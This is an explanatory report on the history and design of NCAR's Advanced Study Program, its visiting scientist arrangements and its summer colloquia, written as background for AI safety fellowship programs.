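# NCAR's Advanced Study Program and visiting scientist programs, and what they suggest for AI safety fellowships

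## What shortage of people was NCAR meant to remedy?

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) is a federally funded research center in Boulder, Colorado, founded in 1960. Its scientists study weather, climate and the upper atmosphere, and it operates aircraft, radars and computers that university researchers can use. Since 1964 its Advanced Study Program has given temporary research posts to recent PhD graduates, and the center also hosts professors, senior scientists and students for long visits. When these programs began, American meteorology had thousands of weather forecasters but only a few hundred researchers. AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, is also a small field that now recruits through fellowships and residencies, so NCAR's experience has some bearing on those programs.

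The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, is NCAR's main sponsor. It contracts the center's management to the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium that universities incorporated in March 1959. UCAR's trustees chose the center's first director, the solar astronomer Walter Orr Roberts, and UCAR signed its contract with NSF in June 1960. This arrangement was unusual at the time. In its 1961 annual report, NSF explained that its general policy was to support research in existing institutions, and it listed only three national centers of this kind, NCAR and two observatories. UCAR had 14 founding members, by the count in NCAR & UCAR News' *The Nineteen Sixties* (2010), and now has 129, according to Merket (2026), in *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*.

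### The workforce in 1958

The proposal for a center came from the National Academy of Sciences, the society of elected scientists that advises the US government. In 1956 its president, Detlev Bronk, appointed a Committee on Meteorology to review research on the atmosphere. Most of the members came from other sciences, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller. They decided early on that research could not expand without more people and set up a separate group to study education and manpower. The National Research Council published the results in *Research and education in meteorology* (January 1958). *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959), from the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, reprinted the whole text. UCAR grew out of this second committee, which consisted mainly of heads of meteorology departments.

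The Academy's committee found that about 90% of working meteorologists worked for the government, split almost evenly between civilians and the military. Of the roughly 5,300 people it counted, 135 worked at colleges and universities. The committee thought this was a poor way to advance a science, and it suspected that the prospect of a government career put many students off.

Meteorologists also had less formal education than any other group of scientists in the survey:

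| Field | Doctorate (%) | No degree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers | 65.2 | 2.7 |
| Psychologists | 55.0 | 0.1 |
| Physicists | 51.1 | 1.7 |
| Chemists | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Biologists | 46.6 | 0.1 |
| Mathematicians | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| Geologists | 16.6 | 3.0 |
| Meteorologists | 8.0 | 24.1 |

Meteorology was also short of young people. Only about 8% of meteorologists were under 30, compared with about 12% of all scientists. A third were between 35 and 39, because the armed forces had trained thousands of young people as forecasters during the Second World War. About four in five of those trainees left the field when the war ended, but those who stayed still outnumbered everyone who came after them. The committee expected a wave of people to pass through the profession, "followed by a disastrous ebb."

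These figures come mostly from an NSF survey of 1953–54, so they were already four years old. The low share of doctorates also partly reflects who counted as a meteorologist. The Weather Bureau, the government's forecasting service, promoted people into professional jobs on experience alone, and the military had enlisted men making forecasts. But leaving out everyone without a degree only raises the share with doctorates to about 10.5%, still well below the geologists' 17%.

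The University Committee estimated in June 1958 that about 300 people with doctorates worked as meteorologists or atmospheric physicists in the United States, half of them at universities. Between 1953 and 1957, universities had produced an average of ten new PhDs a year. *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*, from the National Academies, gives annual figures of 10 to 15 for 1958 and 84 by the late 1970s. The committee wanted to double the national research effort, which meant finding another 300 scientists, and thought universities should produce 50 to 60 PhDs a year. At ten a year, producing the extra 300 would have taken thirty years, and the committee believed that ten a year did not even cover replacements.

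The Academy's committee blamed the shortage of meteorology students largely on ignorance of the field. Students knew meteorology only from the weatherman on television. Because it builds on physics, mathematics and chemistry, they were seldom ready to study it until late in college, and by then many had settled on physics or mathematics. Classroom space and pay don't seem to have been the obstacle. Many departments could have taken 50% to 100% more students in their existing buildings, and meteorologists with doctorates earned a median of $7,850 a year, level with physicists and more than doctorate holders in any other field surveyed.

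Unstable funding also discouraged students from entering meteorology. Most research contracts ran for a year or less, and in the fall of 1957 a ceiling on government spending ended a substantial number of them. Meteorologists had also received only six of the about 900 fellowships that NSF had granted over six years. The committee guessed that meteorology students did not know they could apply.

### The graduate fellowships of 1959

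The University Committee's first remedy was to attract more graduate students. Most students needed financial help, and in meteorology it usually came as an assistantship, a paid job on a professor's research project. But in March 1958 the committee's manpower group reported that universities were not getting enough qualified students to fill the assistantships they had (Hallgren 1974, *The University Corporation and The National Center for Atmospheric Research 1960-1970*). More assistantships would therefore not have helped much by themselves. The committee needed a way to reach physics and chemistry students who had never considered meteorology.

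It first considered a large fellowship program with NSF money, but NSF could not reserve fellowships for a single field. The Ford Foundation did not give fellowships. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation agreed to pay for ten, each worth $4,000 for a calendar year, starting in the academic year 1959–60. The fellowships were for students with a background in mathematics, the physical sciences or engineering who wanted to work on the atmosphere.

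Ten students a year would have made a modest difference, but the committee also wanted the scheme to help fill vacant research assistantships. It expected generous awards to attract many more good applicants than it could fund, and the universities planned to offer assistantships to qualified people who missed out. UCAR's organizers sent out 2,500 announcements in January 1959. At the first meeting of UCAR's trustees that April, Hans Neuberger of Pennsylvania State University, who chaired the award committee, reported that 59 people had applied and four had received awards in March.

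Fifty-nine applicants is a respectable number for a field that was producing ten PhDs a year, and it suggests that people were interested once somebody advertised. The four awards are harder to interpret, because Sloan had agreed to fund ten. The award committee may have found few applicants good enough, or it may have been holding places back for later. It would be more useful to know how many of the other 55 took up assistantships, since the plan was supposed to multiply its effect that way.

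The University Committee tried other kinds of recruiting at the same time. The American Meteorological Society sent research meteorologists to lecture at colleges that did not teach the subject, and the University of Chicago ran a four-week summer workshop for thirty students in 1958. These efforts were slow because, by the committee's estimate, a competent research scientist took three to five years to train after the bachelor's degree. But the committee wanted the new center fully staffed by 1965.

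### How training became a purpose of the center

The main arguments for building a center concerned research rather than training. The University Committee gave four reasons in 1958, and NCAR still used them decades later to describe its founding mission. The problems of the atmosphere were global and needed research on a matching scale. They also required facilities that no single university could maintain, and collaboration among more sciences than one department could manage. Finally, a center could keep research and education together "without unbalancing the university programs." Only this last reason concerns education, and it is mostly an assurance that the center would not harm those programs.

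The department heads had reason to want that assurance. A center with a hundred scientists would be recruiting in a country with about 300 qualified people, half of whom worked in the departments that were supposed to train the next generation. Scientists who met in January 1958 to discuss the Academy's proposal approved it, but accepted that it might draw staff away from the universities at first. A few months later, Henry Houghton of MIT, who chaired the University Committee, and Morris Neiburger of UCLA objected to a draft under which the center would have 300 people within five years. According to Hallgren, they thought this would strip the universities of professional meteorologists.

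To address the shortage, the committee's June 1958 plan called for a scientific staff that was mostly "transient or only quasi-permanent." The committee thought that offering a year or two on leave to work on a hard problem in good conditions was one of the best ways to attract able scientists from every discipline. By February 1959 the planners had settled on 54 permanent scientists and 54 visitors. They also wanted about half of the total to come from physics, mathematics, chemistry and engineering.

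If half the staff were atmospheric scientists, and half of those were permanent, the center needed to hire only 25 to 30 of them over six years. The universities would graduate about 60 in that time even if their output never grew. If all the posts had been permanent, the center would have needed around 54, nearly all of the country's new PhDs in the field. The committee meant that departments could replace the people they lost, not that the center should be staffed with beginners. This is a little optimistic, because a new PhD does not replace an experienced professor, and the same committee had said that ten a year was too few to keep the field at its existing size.

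The planners began to include junior researchers at about this stage. They expected about fifty of the 108 scientists to be senior, and left room among the rest for younger people from many disciplines to learn about atmospheric problems. They wrote that the center "may" offer opportunities for postdoctoral research, but did not commit to it.

The *Outline of a ten-year program* (NCAR, 1961), drawn up in November 1961, made broadening opportunities for postdoctoral work one of NCAR's five goals. Short appointments at NCAR would provide these opportunities and so strengthen the nation's capacity for research. The senior staff set the goals, which Hallgren quotes in full, and the other four concern research, facilities, national planning and international cooperation. In 1958, short appointments had been chiefly a way to staff the center without taking too many scientists from university departments.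 By 1961, NCAR was offering them as a service to the whole field, so much of the benefit would appear at other institutions after people had left Boulder.

### Why a center would offer postdoctoral posts

A postdoctoral position, or postdoc, is a temporary research job for someone who has recently earned a PhD. It usually lasts one to three years and involves little or no teaching. A postdoc is a convenient time to learn new methods or change subject, because the holder has finished being a student and does not yet have a permanent job.

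Charles Keeling's career, which the National Academies present in his own words, shows how a chemist could become an atmospheric scientist without taking a second degree. Keeling finished a chemistry dissertation on polymers in 1953, when chemical companies were eager to hire polymer chemists. He turned them down to become the first postdoc in a new geochemistry department at the California Institute of Technology. With his professor's consent, he put off a study of uranium in granite and built a device for measuring carbon dioxide in air and water. By 1956 he was confident that the concentration in the air was nearly constant, at about 310 parts per million, over large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. That work led to the long record of rising carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. One famous case is not evidence of how often a postdoc turns out this way.

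Keeling did this at a university, but a national center could offer a wider range of equipment and colleagues. A new PhD who wanted to work with research aircraft, radar and a large computer would rarely find them all in one department. The planners also wanted mathematicians, physicists, chemists and meteorologists in one building, a mix that a meteorology department could not supply.

University research funding also made it difficult to offer postdocs. About 90% of the federal money for atmospheric research at universities came from the Defense Department, much of it for small projects on contracts of a year or less. A professor on such contracts could hardly promise a postdoc two years, let alone the freedom to drop the assigned topic as Keeling had. NCAR expected steadier support from NSF. The first fellowship plan had failed because NSF could not set aside fellowships for meteorology.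 A center avoided that problem because any post at NCAR would be in atmospheric research.

Recruiting scientists from other fields was also faster than training new students. A physicist or chemist with a PhD might become useful in a year or two, while a new graduate student needed three to five. The Academy's committee had recognized this in January 1958, when it suggested postdoctoral fellowships to interest scientists from related fields in meteorological problems.

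But a postdoc adds a researcher to the field only if the person comes from another subject or would otherwise have given up research. Meteorology produced ten new doctorates a year, so a program that drew only on those graduates would mostly have moved scarce people from one place to another, even if it trained them well. In 1963 NCAR began a seminar series for recent PhDs, which soon grew into the Advanced Study Program. Its effect on the shortage therefore depended heavily on whom NCAR chose.

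## How did the Advanced Study Program begin, and how does its fellowship work?

Most of the scientists who visited NCAR in its first few years stayed for a summer or less. Roberts, the director, thought these visits worked well, and in 1961 he expected NCAR's first publications to come from them. But a summer is only long enough to finish a project with somebody who already knows the subject. A chemist who wanted to become an atmospheric scientist would need longer.

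In the fall of 1963 NCAR proposed a program of longer appointments, which became the Advanced Study Program (ASP). According to Hallgren, senior scholars would give formal lecture-seminars on advanced research topics, and about ten people a year would hold one-year posts. They would learn about a wide variety of problems in the atmospheric sciences and could pursue some in depth. NCAR meant the program mainly for recent PhDs, but also for people with older doctorates who had had little chance to do research. It also hoped to attract scientists from neighboring fields.

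The plan's ten posts a year matched the number of new meteorology PhDs the whole country produced annually in the mid-1950s. That number had probably grown by 1963, but the plan still more or less depended on attracting people from elsewhere.

Roberts chose Philip Thompson, NCAR's associate director, to run the program. Thompson had been a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force when Roberts recruited him in 1960, and he was in charge of the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences, which studied the lower and middle atmosphere. In October 1963 UCAR's trustees allowed Roberts to free Thompson from that job, and William Kellogg took over the laboratory. It had 14 research programs by then and was still far below its planned strength, so NCAR was giving up a good deal by moving Thompson to a program of ten mostly junior people.

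Some accounts date ASP to 1963 and others to 1964. The seminars came before the fellowships, and a photograph in UCAR's collection, *Early NCAR postgraduate seminar, 1963*, shows one of them. NCAR appointed the first fellows in 1964 and counts anniversaries from that year, so ASP turned 50 in the fall of 2014.

### From three fellows to ten

NCAR made only three appointments in 1964 because it was short of money. For the budget year that began that July, it had asked for $13.6 million for everything except a new computer, but it got $7.8 million. Hallgren reports five appointments for 1965–66 and ten for 1966–67, so the program reached its planned size about three years after the proposal. The seminars ran every spring and fall.

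The fellowships did not fit everyone's idea of NCAR's purpose. In March 1966 a committee of university scientists reviewing NCAR for UCAR's members argued that its central objective should be major research achievements. Roberts and several university representatives objected that this changed the original plan, under which NCAR was to improve atmospheric research as a whole and respond to the universities' needs. ASP made much more sense under the original plan, because a fellow who left after a year for a university job was a loss to NCAR's own research groups but not to the field. However, the committee also wanted a steady turnover of research staff, and one-year posts would provide some.

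The same committee had agreed to decide how to evaluate the fellowships. In 1965 it listed this last of four tasks, after NCAR's research, goals and facilities, and the reviews Hallgren describes from the next four years dealt with research and facilities. NCAR missed an opportunity to keep track of its first eighteen or so fellows and of similar people who had not come to Boulder, which would have been far easier in the 1960s than it is now.

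### The Fleischmann Building

ASP got its own building in 1969, and private donors paid for most of it. Federal budget cuts had repeatedly removed construction money from NCAR's requests, so in January 1967 Roberts applied to the Max C. Fleischmann Foundation of Nevada. The foundation had already given $30,000 for UCAR's graduate fellowships in 1964.

The foundation gave $100,000 that spring and had raised that to $125,000 by the time construction began. The El Pomar Foundation gave $25,000, the building contractors gave $2,800, and UCAR added $25,000 from its reserves. Outside donors covered about 86% of the $177,800 total. NSF provided an acre of land and agreed to pay for maintenance and running costs, and UCAR agreed to hand the property to the government after 25 years.

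I. M. Pei, the architect of NCAR's main laboratory on the same site, designed the building. The ground-breaking was on September 3, 1968, according to NCAR Archives' *Fleischmann Building, 1967 -1982*, and ASP moved in in July 1969. The archive describes the building as UCAR's administrative headquarters, while Hallgren says it was for ASP. Both descriptions are fair, because UCAR's president had an office there from the start. ASP later moved to the main laboratory and the president's office stayed, as NCAR & UCAR News reported in 2010.

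The move probably mattered more to the fellows than the building did. A separate building makes it easy for fellows to get to know each other, but they also need to meet the scientists they might work with, most of whom were in the laboratories.

### Later directors and longer terms

Thompson was still running ASP in 1966, when it held its first summer colloquium, a course for graduate students. By 1967 he also headed a new department of atmospheric dynamics. Maura Hagan, who studies the upper atmosphere, directed ASP from 2005 to 2010. Chris Davis, a meteorologist who first came to NCAR as a postdoctoral fellow in 1990, succeeded her. In UCAR's *Chris Davis takes the helm of ASP* (2010), Davis said he wanted to help participants establish their research paths and form collaborations that would continue long after they left.

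Most of the changes UCAR has publicized under later directors concern activities around the fellowship. In 1998 ASP started a lecture series named after Thompson, which brings well-known scientists to NCAR for short visits. In 2011, under Davis, it lengthened the summer colloquium from two weeks to three, according to UCAR's *The ASP Summer Colloquium* (2011).

The most important change to the fellowship was the move from one-year to two-year posts, which is hard to date. The 1963 plan was for one-year posts. NCAR & UCAR News described stays of "one to two years" in 2010, and by 2014 UCAR was calling ASP a two-year program. The change may have been gradual, with some fellows getting a second year before everyone did.

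A second year matters a lot to a fellow who is changing subjects. Academic hiring is slow, and ASP's own recruitment takes about a year from application to arrival. If the next employer hires on a similar schedule, a one-year fellow has to start applying almost immediately, before having any new work to show. A two-year fellow can spend most of the first year on research.

### Applying for a fellowship

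NCAR now recruits fellows once a year. Applications for the latest round closed on October 25, 2026, and successful applicants will get offers by April 2027 and typically start that October, according to NCAR's *Prospective Applicants to ASP*.

Applicants need a PhD or Doctor of Science degree in an area related to NCAR's work. Besides atmospheric scientists, NCAR accepts physicists, chemists, applied mathematicians, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, along with specialists in fields such as biology and economics. Students can apply before they graduate, but they must have defended their thesis and made all the revisions before they start the fellowship.

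NCAR considers people only case by case if they got their doctorates more than five years before applying. In the previous year's call, *Prospective Applicants*, NCAR also said it did not generally encourage them to apply. In 1963, by contrast, NCAR specifically wanted to reach some older PhDs who had missed out on research.

Under the 2025 call, applicants submitted a cover letter, a CV and a research proposal of at most three pages, plus a fourth page for citations. The proposal had to explain what they wanted to study, why they would benefit from doing it at NCAR with guidance from its staff, and what wider benefits the work might have. NCAR posted examples of successful proposals and held online information sessions.

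NCAR advised applicants to talk to its scientists about their ideas and each laboratory's priorities, and offered to introduce people who had no contacts there. But NCAR scientists could not help write a proposal or comment on a draft. This rule makes it harder for a laboratory to use ASP as a source of free labor by writing up a project it already wants done and finding a new PhD to submit it. It also reduces the advantage of applicants who already know somebody at NCAR, although they can still find out what a laboratory is interested in.

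Applicants also choose a host. In 2025 they had to name one or two NCAR laboratories relevant to their research and explain their choice. NCAR used these answers to decide which of its scientists should assess each application. ASP needs hosts because it has no scientific specialty of its own. It supports NCAR's other units, according to NCAR's *previous asp colloquia*.

Under the 1963 plan, fellows would come to Boulder, hear about many atmospheric problems and then pursue some of them. Applicants now have to propose a problem before they arrive, which is usually easier for a new PhD in meteorology than for a physicist who has never studied the atmosphere. Talking with NCAR staff helps, but the physicist has to be interested enough to start the conversation.

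### How NCAR chooses

Each year NCAR's associate directors, who head its main units, nominate members of their scientific staff to a selection committee, according to NCAR's description of the postdoc committees. Staff from the laboratories that will host the fellows therefore judge the applications.

The main selection criteria for 2026 were scientific ability and potential, "especially as indicated by originality and independence"; a match between the applicant's interests and NCAR's research opportunities; leadership potential; and commitment to teamwork. NCAR has also tried to include a range of universities and student backgrounds in each group of fellows, according to its *ASP Postdoctoral Fellowship Program*.

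Fellows' freedom to choose their research is limited by the need to fit NCAR's work. An original proposal that no laboratory can support will probably fail, and it probably should, since the fellow would have nobody to learn from. But NCAR has recently begun to steer applicants more directly. In 2026 it asked them to explain how their work would support "building national resilience," the first theme of its strategic plan. Its examples included research on hazardous storms, wildfires, extreme temperatures and the effects of magnetic storms on infrastructure.

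NCAR still accepts basic research under this theme if applicants can explain how it might support resilience in the longer term. Most atmospheric scientists could meet this loose requirement without changing their plans much. The description of the fellowship also changed slightly. In 2025 NCAR wrote that it expected all fellows "to choose their own research directions." In 2026 it left this out, although it still offered "considerable freedom" and made fellows responsible for designing and carrying out their projects. I would not read too much into one missing phrase, but fellows have more freedom when they choose a research direction than when they only design a project within one.

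ASP is hard to get into. *NCAR's Program for Young Scientists Celebrates 50 Years of Innovative Weather Research* (Byrne, 2014), a report for the forecasting company AccuWeather, gives Davis's figure of 10 fellows a year from 120 to 130 applicants, or about 8%. The intake has since fallen to about eight in the 2025 call and seven in the 2026 call. If the number of applicants has stayed the same, seven places would mean accepting 5% to 6% of them.

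Such a low acceptance rate makes it hard to judge how the fellowship affects people's careers. NCAR picks applicants for their originality and leadership potential, so many of them would probably have done well anyway. The 110 to 120 people it turned down each year would make a useful comparison group, especially those who narrowly missed a place.

### Pay and length of stay

Fellows can stay for up to two years, and some leave early to take jobs. Those chosen in the 2026 round will receive $82,650 in the first year and $85,520 in the second. They also get health and life insurance, at least $3,500 a year for scientific travel, and help with moving costs if they live far enough from Boulder. They must move to Boulder and work at NCAR full time.

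*Postdoc Fellowships at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, Boulder, CO* (Moulton, 2021) lists the 2021 salary as $70,270. First-year pay has therefore risen by about 18% in five years, while the travel allowance has stayed at $3,500.

On these figures, if NCAR took seven new fellows a year and all stayed for two years, it would have 14 fellows at a time and pay them roughly $1.2 million a year. That excludes insurance, travel, moving costs, computing and the time of the staff who advise them. At the 2014 intake, NCAR would have had up to 20 fellows at a time.

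### What fellows do

Fellows spend most of their time on their own research, with advice from NCAR scientists and engineers. If a new fellow hasn't found anyone to work with, ASP staff introduce them to potential collaborators. Russ Schumacher, a former fellow who went on to Colorado State University, said in UCAR's *A seedbed of greatness* (2014) that ASP "puts a lot of power in the hands of a young scientist." He said fellows largely found their own way but could turn to some of the world's leading atmospheric scientists for help.

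Davis told Byrne about one fellow who used this freedom, a chemical engineer who had experience simulating individual particles and applied it to water droplets passing between the ocean and the air. Sea spray of this kind may affect hurricanes, and NCAR did not normally run such simulations. Another fellow worked on a prototype of a new type of weather radar for research aircraft. Davis and Schumacher both had reason to speak well of the program, and a director will naturally pick the best examples. But the chemical engineer is the kind of person Thompson's program was meant to attract.

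Fellows with so much freedom may drift, or spend two years on a problem that was never going to work. ASP's research reviews, in which fellows present their work to each other, should help prevent this. NCAR's guidance (2024) asks fellows to explain why their work matters and how they plan to do it, rather than treat the review as a small seminar or dwell on results. They can also bring projects they have not started yet. This is sensible, because advice is most useful while a fellow can still change the plan. The reviews also let fellows practice explaining their work to people from other disciplines.

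Fellows also help run the program. NCAR (2022) asked each fellow to serve on at least one committee, such as those organizing the research reviews, lectures, or professional development events. The fellows nominate and select up to two distinguished lecturers a year. Past Thompson lecturers include the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen and the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon. The visiting lecturers give a formal talk, hear about the fellows' research, and advise them on it. Choosing the speaker is a good way for new PhDs to meet a senior scientist who would otherwise be hard to reach.

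NCAR also expects fellows to do some community service, such as committee work, mentoring students or public outreach. Its career training includes grant writing, public speaking and peer review. Grant writing is particularly useful for fellows who go on to universities, since they will need to raise money for their own research.

Some support continues after the fellowship ends. Mary Hayden, a former fellow who stayed at NCAR to work on health and climate, told UCAR that Hagan kept supporting her work after both had left the program. Hayden thought other fellows had had the same experience.

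### How a fellow differs from a postdoc on a grant

Many postdocs are hired to work on a professor's research grant, on a project the professor has already described to a funding agency. They usually need the right skills from the start, and the job lasts as long as the funding does. Professors differ a lot in how much independence they allow, but they remain responsible to the agency for the promised work.

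ASP fellows propose their own projects, and ASP pays their salaries. No NCAR scientist has to win a grant before a fellow can start, and the host has less reason to insist on a particular result. A fellow whose first idea fails can try another without putting someone else's grant at risk.

This arrangement especially helps people who want to change fields. A professor with two years of funding and a project to finish will tend to hire someone who already knows the subject, because it is risky to spend the first six months teaching meteorology to a mathematician. ASP can take that risk more easily because it exists to develop researchers and has not promised a specific result from each fellow.

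A grant-funded job has advantages too. The postdoc joins a project that someone experienced has planned and reviewers have usually approved, often with data and colleagues already in place. That can lead to earlier publications, which matter a great deal to someone who will be looking for a job within two years. A fellow has to come up with a good problem, find collaborators and finish the work in the same period. The fellowship suits people who are already fairly independent when they finish their PhDs, and NCAR selects for that.

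## How did long visits, faculty exchanges and summer colloquia work?

An ASP fellowship suited people who had just finished a PhD and had no job to leave. Professors had classes to teach, and graduate students had theses to write under advisors elsewhere, so NCAR needed other arrangements for them, lasting from a few weeks to a year. It also had to work out who would pay a scientist employed by one institution but working at another.

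### University scientists in Boulder

NCAR hosted visiting scientists before it had its own building. In June 1961 it moved into temporary quarters in a University of Colorado armory, and that summer several scientists came from universities and other institutions, including some universities that did not belong to UCAR.

Meanwhile, UCAR's trustees had a committee working on rules for such appointments. It was led by Morris Neiburger, who in 1958 had objected to the planned size of the center. In October 1961, Hallgren reports, the committee recommended giving Roberts as much discretion as possible until NCAR had enough experience to write specific rules. The main criterion for an appointment would be whether it advanced the atmospheric sciences as a whole. The appointment should "neither benefit nor penalize the visitor," financially or otherwise.

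This principle is harder to follow than it sounds. If professors have to give up salary or pay rent in two cities, mostly those who can afford it will visit. But if a visit pays better than their own jobs, people may come for the money, and universities will have to compete with NCAR to keep their staff. Some department heads were already unhappy about NCAR's recruiting in 1961. They probably found it easier to give someone a few months' leave when the visit came with no bonus.

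The trustees approved a formal policy on visiting scientists in October 1962. Hallgren does not give its terms, but she describes one group it covered. The High Altitude Observatory, which studied the Sun, had merged with UCAR at the end of 1961, and some of its scientists also held appointments at the University of Colorado. From July 1964, they could hold an appointment from the university or from NCAR, but not both. University staff who worked at the observatory then had the same standing as visitors from anywhere else, so the local university lost an advantage over UCAR's other members.

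UCAR created a more prestigious visiting post in 1963. That January its Executive Committee let Roberts spend up to $20,000 of UCAR's management fee on activities outside NCAR's normal programs. This money became known as the Venture Fund, and its first commitment was to a fellowship named after Carl-Gustaf Rossby, the meteorologist who had co-chaired the Academy's committee until his death in 1957. The American Meteorological Society would choose a distinguished researcher to spend six months at NCAR.

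Six months gives an established scientist time to start something new with people in Boulder and still fits into a sabbatical. The society chose the visitor, so NCAR's laboratories could not simply invite their friends, but the society might choose somebody whose interests had little to do with NCAR's research. The fund was also rather small to rely on. In 1964 Roberts committed $28,587 from it, more than the whole original allowance, to lease a research aircraft for four months. UCAR then agreed to top the fund up to $40,000 each year.

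UCAR's members also considered letting an outside body choose foreign visitors. In March 1965 they agreed that NCAR could usefully become a national research institute of the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate. Such institutes had to accept qualified foreign scientists whom the organization designated.

Scientists who mainly wanted to use NCAR's equipment paid part of the cost. NCAR funded a balloon station in Palestine, Texas, but expected university users to pay for their own balloons and helium. In 1965 NSF decided that federal law required NCAR to turn these payments over to the Treasury, so NCAR could no longer use them to replace what it had supplied. UCAR solved the problem in January 1966 with a $100,000 revolving fund. It bought supplies with the money, and users repaid the fund.

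### NCAR scientists at the universities

Visits to Boulder temporarily took professors away from their departments. In January 1965 Roberts proposed sending NCAR scientists to universities as well. They would become affiliate professors, with a long-term place on a university's staff, while remaining at NCAR. Roberts wanted to encourage them to spend a semester at the university every two years.

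The version that went to UCAR's trustees that October was a little less demanding. An appointment would last three years, during which the scientist would spend at least one full semester at the university. NCAR would pay half the scientist's salary for that semester, and presumably the university would pay the rest. NCAR would also pay the full cost of shorter visits, up to six weeks a year.

If a semester lasts about four months, an affiliate professor who used the whole allowance would spend about eight months out of three years at the university. NCAR would pay for the equivalent of six of those months.

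In a semester, a scientist can teach a whole course and get to know the students. But doctoral students need advice for several years, and the annual visits would let an affiliate professor keep supervising them after the semester ended.

The Executive Committee approved in principle an affiliate professorship at Colorado State University for Patrick Squires, one of NCAR's first scientific staff. The university is about an hour's drive from Boulder. A semester at a more distant member, such as Florida State, would have been much harder for a scientist with a family.

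### Turnover among the permanent staff

Unlike visitors and fellows, who come for a limited time, permanent staff may stay for decades. The original plan for NCAR called for as many visitors as permanent scientists. In March 1966 the university committee reviewing NCAR asked for procedures to ensure "deliberate, orderly, and continuing turnover of a substantial fraction of the research staff." It also suggested that NCAR consider a system of ranks. Ranks could help because each promotion is an occasion to decide whether someone should stay, as it is for assistant professors at universities.

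Turnover would have made room for new people when NCAR's budget requests were regularly cut, and it would have sent experienced researchers back to the universities. But some of NCAR's most valuable work took many years. Akira Kasahara and Warren Washington began developing a computer model of the global atmosphere in 1964, and by 1970 scientists were using it to plan an international observing system. A team that changed completely every two years would have struggled to build that model.

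The committee asked for a substantial fraction of the staff to turn over, so NCAR could still have kept people like Kasahara and Washington. UCAR's trustees referred the report to their own committees and to NCAR's staff. Turnover is a much harder reform than inviting more visitors, because NCAR would have been making decisions about its own employees' jobs.

### The first summer colloquia

ASP's summer colloquia let graduate students spend time at NCAR without interrupting a semester. The first ran from July 5 to August 12, 1966, and covered thermal convection, in which warmer, lighter fluid rises through cooler fluid. Convection produces thunderstorms and carries heat through the outer part of the Sun, so meteorologists and astronomers both had reason to attend. According to NCAR's *Thermal Convection* (1966), the topics included laboratory experiments, satellite observations, theories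 of when convection begins, and the behavior of rising bubbles and plumes.

Eighteen lecturers and 15 students from 22 universities took part. According to UCAR in 2011, the early colloquia often had just one lecture a day. The students took notes, revised them and discussed the material. They also wrote summaries and brief reports on their own research.

The format had changed little by 1970, when a colloquium on convective clouds ran from July 6 to August 18, according to NCAR's *The Microphysics and Dynamics of Convective Clouds*. The daily routine is clearest for the 1974 colloquium, because *Subsynoptic Extratropical Weather Systems* (Shapiro, 1974) includes dated notes of the main lectures. Melvyn Shapiro, an NCAR scientist, coordinated the course, which met in the Fleischmann Building. It covered fronts, squall lines, tornadoes and other weather systems smaller than the large highs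 and lows on a weather map.

Noel LaSeur of Florida State University gave ten lectures between June 17 and July 2, and Arnt Eliassen of the University of Oslo gave ten between July 8 and July 30. They lectured at most once a day, Monday to Thursday. In the afternoons, participants could attend 26 seminars by scientists from universities, government agencies and NCAR. There was also a week-long workshop on short-range forecasting models, with speakers from the British, Swedish and Japanese weather services. It probably took place during the week-long break in Eliassen's lectures.

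The 17 participants came from 15 institutions. More than 30 people gave seminars or workshop talks, about twice the number of participants. Two participants gave seminars of their own. A student who came mainly to hear LaSeur and Eliassen would also have met many of the people then researching the subject.

Participants had to work with the lecturers to write up the lectures. John Cahir of Pennsylvania State University, for example, wrote the notes for LaSeur's first lecture. The notes filled two volumes and more than 800 pages. Shapiro warned that they were not publications and that nobody should quote them as such, but they gave people who had not been in Boulder an account of the subject. Writing the notes must also have helped the participants, since explaining a lecture on paper usually shows you which parts you didn't understand.

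In 1966 NCAR also started two summer courses about research tools. In an eight-week course at its aviation facility, graduate students learned the uses and limits of aircraft in atmospheric research. The computing facility set up a similar course on high-speed computers. Both were still running at the end of the decade. A student could use these skills on almost any later project, while a colloquium was most useful to someone who wanted to work on that year's topic.

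### How the colloquium changed

Later colloquia often gave students more to do. At some, according to UCAR, students carried out individual or team research and presented preliminary results before going home. In 2009, for example, students at a colloquium on observing instruments designed a field campaign using aircraft and ground equipment.

The colloquium became much shorter, partly because of budget pressure, and by about 2010 it lasted two weeks. Students liked it but said they did not have time to complete an independent research project. They also wanted more time to absorb the lectures and meet NCAR's researchers.

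In 2011, ASP added the third week in the middle of the colloquium and opened it to experienced researchers. Some lecturers had asked for an event like this because scientific conferences had grown too large and crowded for long discussions. ASP planned for about 50 people, roughly half of them students, with a few main lectures, panel discussions and free time to work together. It looked for partners to help with the cost and that year joined with US CLIVAR, a research program on climate variability.

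ASP intended to make the longer event permanent, but NCAR's general description of ASP lists the colloquium as two weeks long, so the third week may not have lasted. In two weeks students can get an overview of a subject, meet people whose papers they have read, and plan a project, but they will seldom finish one. The early colloquia lasted three times as long, and with one lecture a day, much more of that time was free.

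### The summer program at Woods Hole

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts had been running a similar summer program since 1959. Its subject was geophysical fluid dynamics, the physics of moving fluids in oceans, atmospheres, planets and stars. WHOI's *Notes on the 1966 Summer Study Program in Geophysical Fluid Dynamics* (1966) allows a comparison with NCAR's first colloquium, held the same summer:

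| | NCAR colloquium, 1966 | Woods Hole program, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 5 to August 12 | Lectures from June 27 to August 25 |
| Students | 15 | 9 |
| Senior scientists | 18 lecturers | 22 staff and participants, some for less than half the program |
| Subjects | Thermal convection | Rotating fluids, turbulence, ocean circulation, galaxies |
| Students' written work | Lecture notes, summaries and reports on their existing research | Lecture notes and a manuscript from a research lecture |

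The programs began in much the same way, with students writing up lectures. In the first two lectures at Woods Hole, the oceanographer Melvin Stern calculated how much the Earth's rotation flattens it. A simple balance of forces gave about one part in 500. When Stern included the gravity of the bulge, the answer became one part in 230, compared with a measured value of one in 297. His calculation assumed uniform density, but the Earth is denser toward its center. Moiz Rasiwala, an astrophysicist from the Sorbonne, wrote the notes. The calculation is a good exercise for a beginner, who can learn as much from the mistake in the simple method as from the final answer.

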